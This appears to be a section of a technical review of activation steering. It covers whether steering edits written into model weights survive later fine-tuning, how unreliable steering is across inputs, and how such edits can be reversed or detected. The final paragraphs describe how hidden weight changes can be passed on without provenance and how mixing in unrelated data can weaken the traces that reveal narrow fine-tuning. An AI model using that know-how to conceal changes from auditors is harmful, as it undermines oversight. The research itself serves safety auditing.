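Companies often fine-tune models that others have released. Glass and colleagues tested whether steering embedded in the weights survives this fine-tuning, using five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. An earlier version of their study, *Does Downstream Fine-Tuning Undo Embedded Activation Steering?*, appeared at an ICLR workshop in 2026.

One experiment made models answer more briefly. A direction was computed from prompts with and without an instruction to be brief, and was then strengthened in the weights with the scaling formula. Strengthening every layer equally had produced broken text, so an automatic search chose a strength for each layer that gave short answers and changed little on ordinary prompts. The test used 300 questions that invite long answers, each with an instruction to be very brief. The instruction was necessary because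 scaling only strengthens a feature that is already present to some degree.

They then trained all the weights in one of two ways. Supervised training used 262,144 examples from OpenOrca, a general collection of instructions and answers. Reinforcement learning used a reward model and ran for about 420 steps on conversations from Anthropic's public dataset. The table gives the average answer length in tokens.

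| Model | Original | Edited | Edited, then supervised training | Edited, then reinforcement learning | Not edited, reinforcement learning only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 82.2 | 53.2 | 53.2 | 54.6 | 85.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 169.8 | 85.1 | 70.2 | 77.4 | 131.3 |
| Llama-3-8B | 129.6 | 76.0 | 64.3 | 75.1 | 121.4 |
| Qwen3-14B | 30.8 | 17.1 | 26.8 | 15.3 | 30.0 |
| SOLAR-10.7B | 126.5 | 72.1 | 128.2 | 74.5 | 111.6 |

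Glass and colleagues define preservation as the share of the original shortening that remains after training. It averaged 103% after reinforcement learning and 73% after supervised training. But reinforcement learning also shortened the answers of most unedited models. Compared with unedited models given the same training, the edit still shortened answers by an average of 36.5 tokens, down from 47.1 before training, so about 77% of its effect remained.

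The paper has no such comparison for supervised training. The three Llama models stayed brief, but training on OpenOrca's answers may have made them briefer anyway. The effect vanished on SOLAR and mostly vanished on Qwen, although Qwen's answers were already so short that the change was only about ten tokens. The two kinds of training also used different data, and reinforcement learning used a learning rate ten times lower, so the results don't show that one method preserves the effect better than the other.

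The other target was a safety-related behaviour that the edit had weakened. Much of it returned after supervised training, whose data contained a few examples of the behaviour, but hardly any returned after reinforcement learning. Glass and colleagues conclude that an edit's effect fades when the new training data contradict it. This fits the safety results but doesn't explain SOLAR's long answers, since few examples in the data directly contradicted brevity. Glass and colleagues also didn't vary the amount of contradicting data, which would have tested their conclusion directly.

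The edits stayed in the weights even where the behaviour reverted. Across all 20 runs, training reversed at most 0.79% of an edit. Glass and colleagues take this to mean that models work around the edit. The small reversal is unsurprising, because training changed the weights along the steering direction by only about 1% of their original size, and so had little chance of reversing a much larger edit. The result does show that small changes spread over a network can cancel the effect of a large one. Someone who checks only the weights could therefore wrongly assume that the edit still works.

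All these edits came from a formula, so the results don't show how long the effects of CASAL, LoRRA or a steered teacher survive further training. The experiment also didn't compare the edited models with models trained to be brief in the ordinary way.

### Steering that works on some inputs and not others

Making steering last is of little use if the steering was unreliable to begin with. In 2024 Daniel Tan and colleagues found that the same vector could have very different effects on different inputs, and that some vectors stopped working after reasonable changes to the prompt. Kunda and colleagues cite this finding as one of several reports of inconsistent results on unfamiliar inputs, and Li, Fastowski and colleagues, in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, say that steering is well documented to be brittle.

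Newer results show that the effect of steering also varies between models. In the experiments with writing styles, difference-of-means vectors produced bullet points in 58.7% of the relevant responses on Mistral but only 25.9% on Qwen. *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity* reports that steering against stereotypes worked as intended in pretrained models but not in fine-tuned ones. The effect can even wear off within a response. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues steered models off topic and found that the models sometimes returned to the task while the steering was still active, in 3.8% of cases with Llama-3.3-70B and in less than 1% with smaller models.

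A vector turned into a bias inherits all of this, because it gives the same output as run-time steering on every input. A trained replacement might do better or worse. If steering with v pushes 80% of inputs the right way and 20% the wrong way, a student trained to match all the steered activations learns the failures along with the successes. A developer could drop the failures from the training data, as Heyman and Vandeputte mostly did for PSR. The student's behaviour on inputs like the dropped ones would then depend on how it generalises.

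CASAL's tests on other datasets compared average rates, which can hide such differences. A better test would run the steered model and the trained one on the same inputs and count how often each succeeds where the other fails. *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (2026) proposes further checks for run-time steering that would suit trained models equally well. For example, when a model is steered to refuse fewer harmless requests, the paper measures whether it does so, and also whether it keeps its unrelated abilities, still refuses harmful requests and stays safe when a prompt is designed to mislead it.

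### Switching off, recording and inspecting

An operator who steers at run time can change the strength or turn the steering off between requests. If the strength varies by token, as in the method of Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues, the software can also record which tokens were steered and by how much. Such a log would help someone investigating a bad answer. Once the same effect is in the weights, there is no separate steering strength to record.

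In *From Weights to Activations*, Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) compare ways of adapting models and similarly distinguish fine-tuning, which is hard to reverse, from methods that leave the weights unchanged, which are easy to reverse. In practice, how easily fine-tuning can be reversed depends largely on what the developer has kept. Anyone with the original weights can go back to them, and a LoRA stored as a separate file can be left out.

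Without a copy of the original weights, only some edits can be reversed. If the edit added αv to a bias, subtracting αv restores it. If the edit strengthened a direction by half, removing a third of the result undoes it, which takes 6 back to 4 in the earlier example. Removing a direction completely cannot be undone from the weights alone, because outputs of (4, 2) and (6, 2) both become (0, 2). If the model has been trained further since the edit, reversing the edit may not restore the old behaviour, because the rest of the network may have adapted to it.

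Glass and colleagues prefer run-time steering where the software allows it, because the operator can recompute the vector after fine-tuning. This suits a company that runs its own model. When a model's weights are public, however, people who download it can leave out the steering code, perhaps without knowing it exists. A change in the weights is included in the download, which is useful if the change is a safeguard but dangerous if it is harmful. Sun and colleagues warn that people may pass on edited models without a clear record of where they came from.

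Anyone who has the original model can inspect the edits to some extent. Subtracting the old weights from the new ones reveals a rank-one edit and its direction. Steer2Edit's edits can also be listed component by component. In those lists, safety and truthfulness depended mainly on a few attention heads, and reasoning length on many neurons across the network.

Changes made by training are harder to read, but they can leave traces. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after fine-tuning on a narrow subject. The difference in activations on the first few tokens of random text indicated the subject, and adding that difference as a steering vector produced text resembling the training data. An automated investigator that used these signals identified the purpose of the fine-tuning far more accurately than one that could only prompt the model. According to a summary of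 the work, *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, the traces weaken when the training data include unrelated conversations. Developers often mix in such data to protect a model's other behaviour, and doing so may also make the change harder to find.
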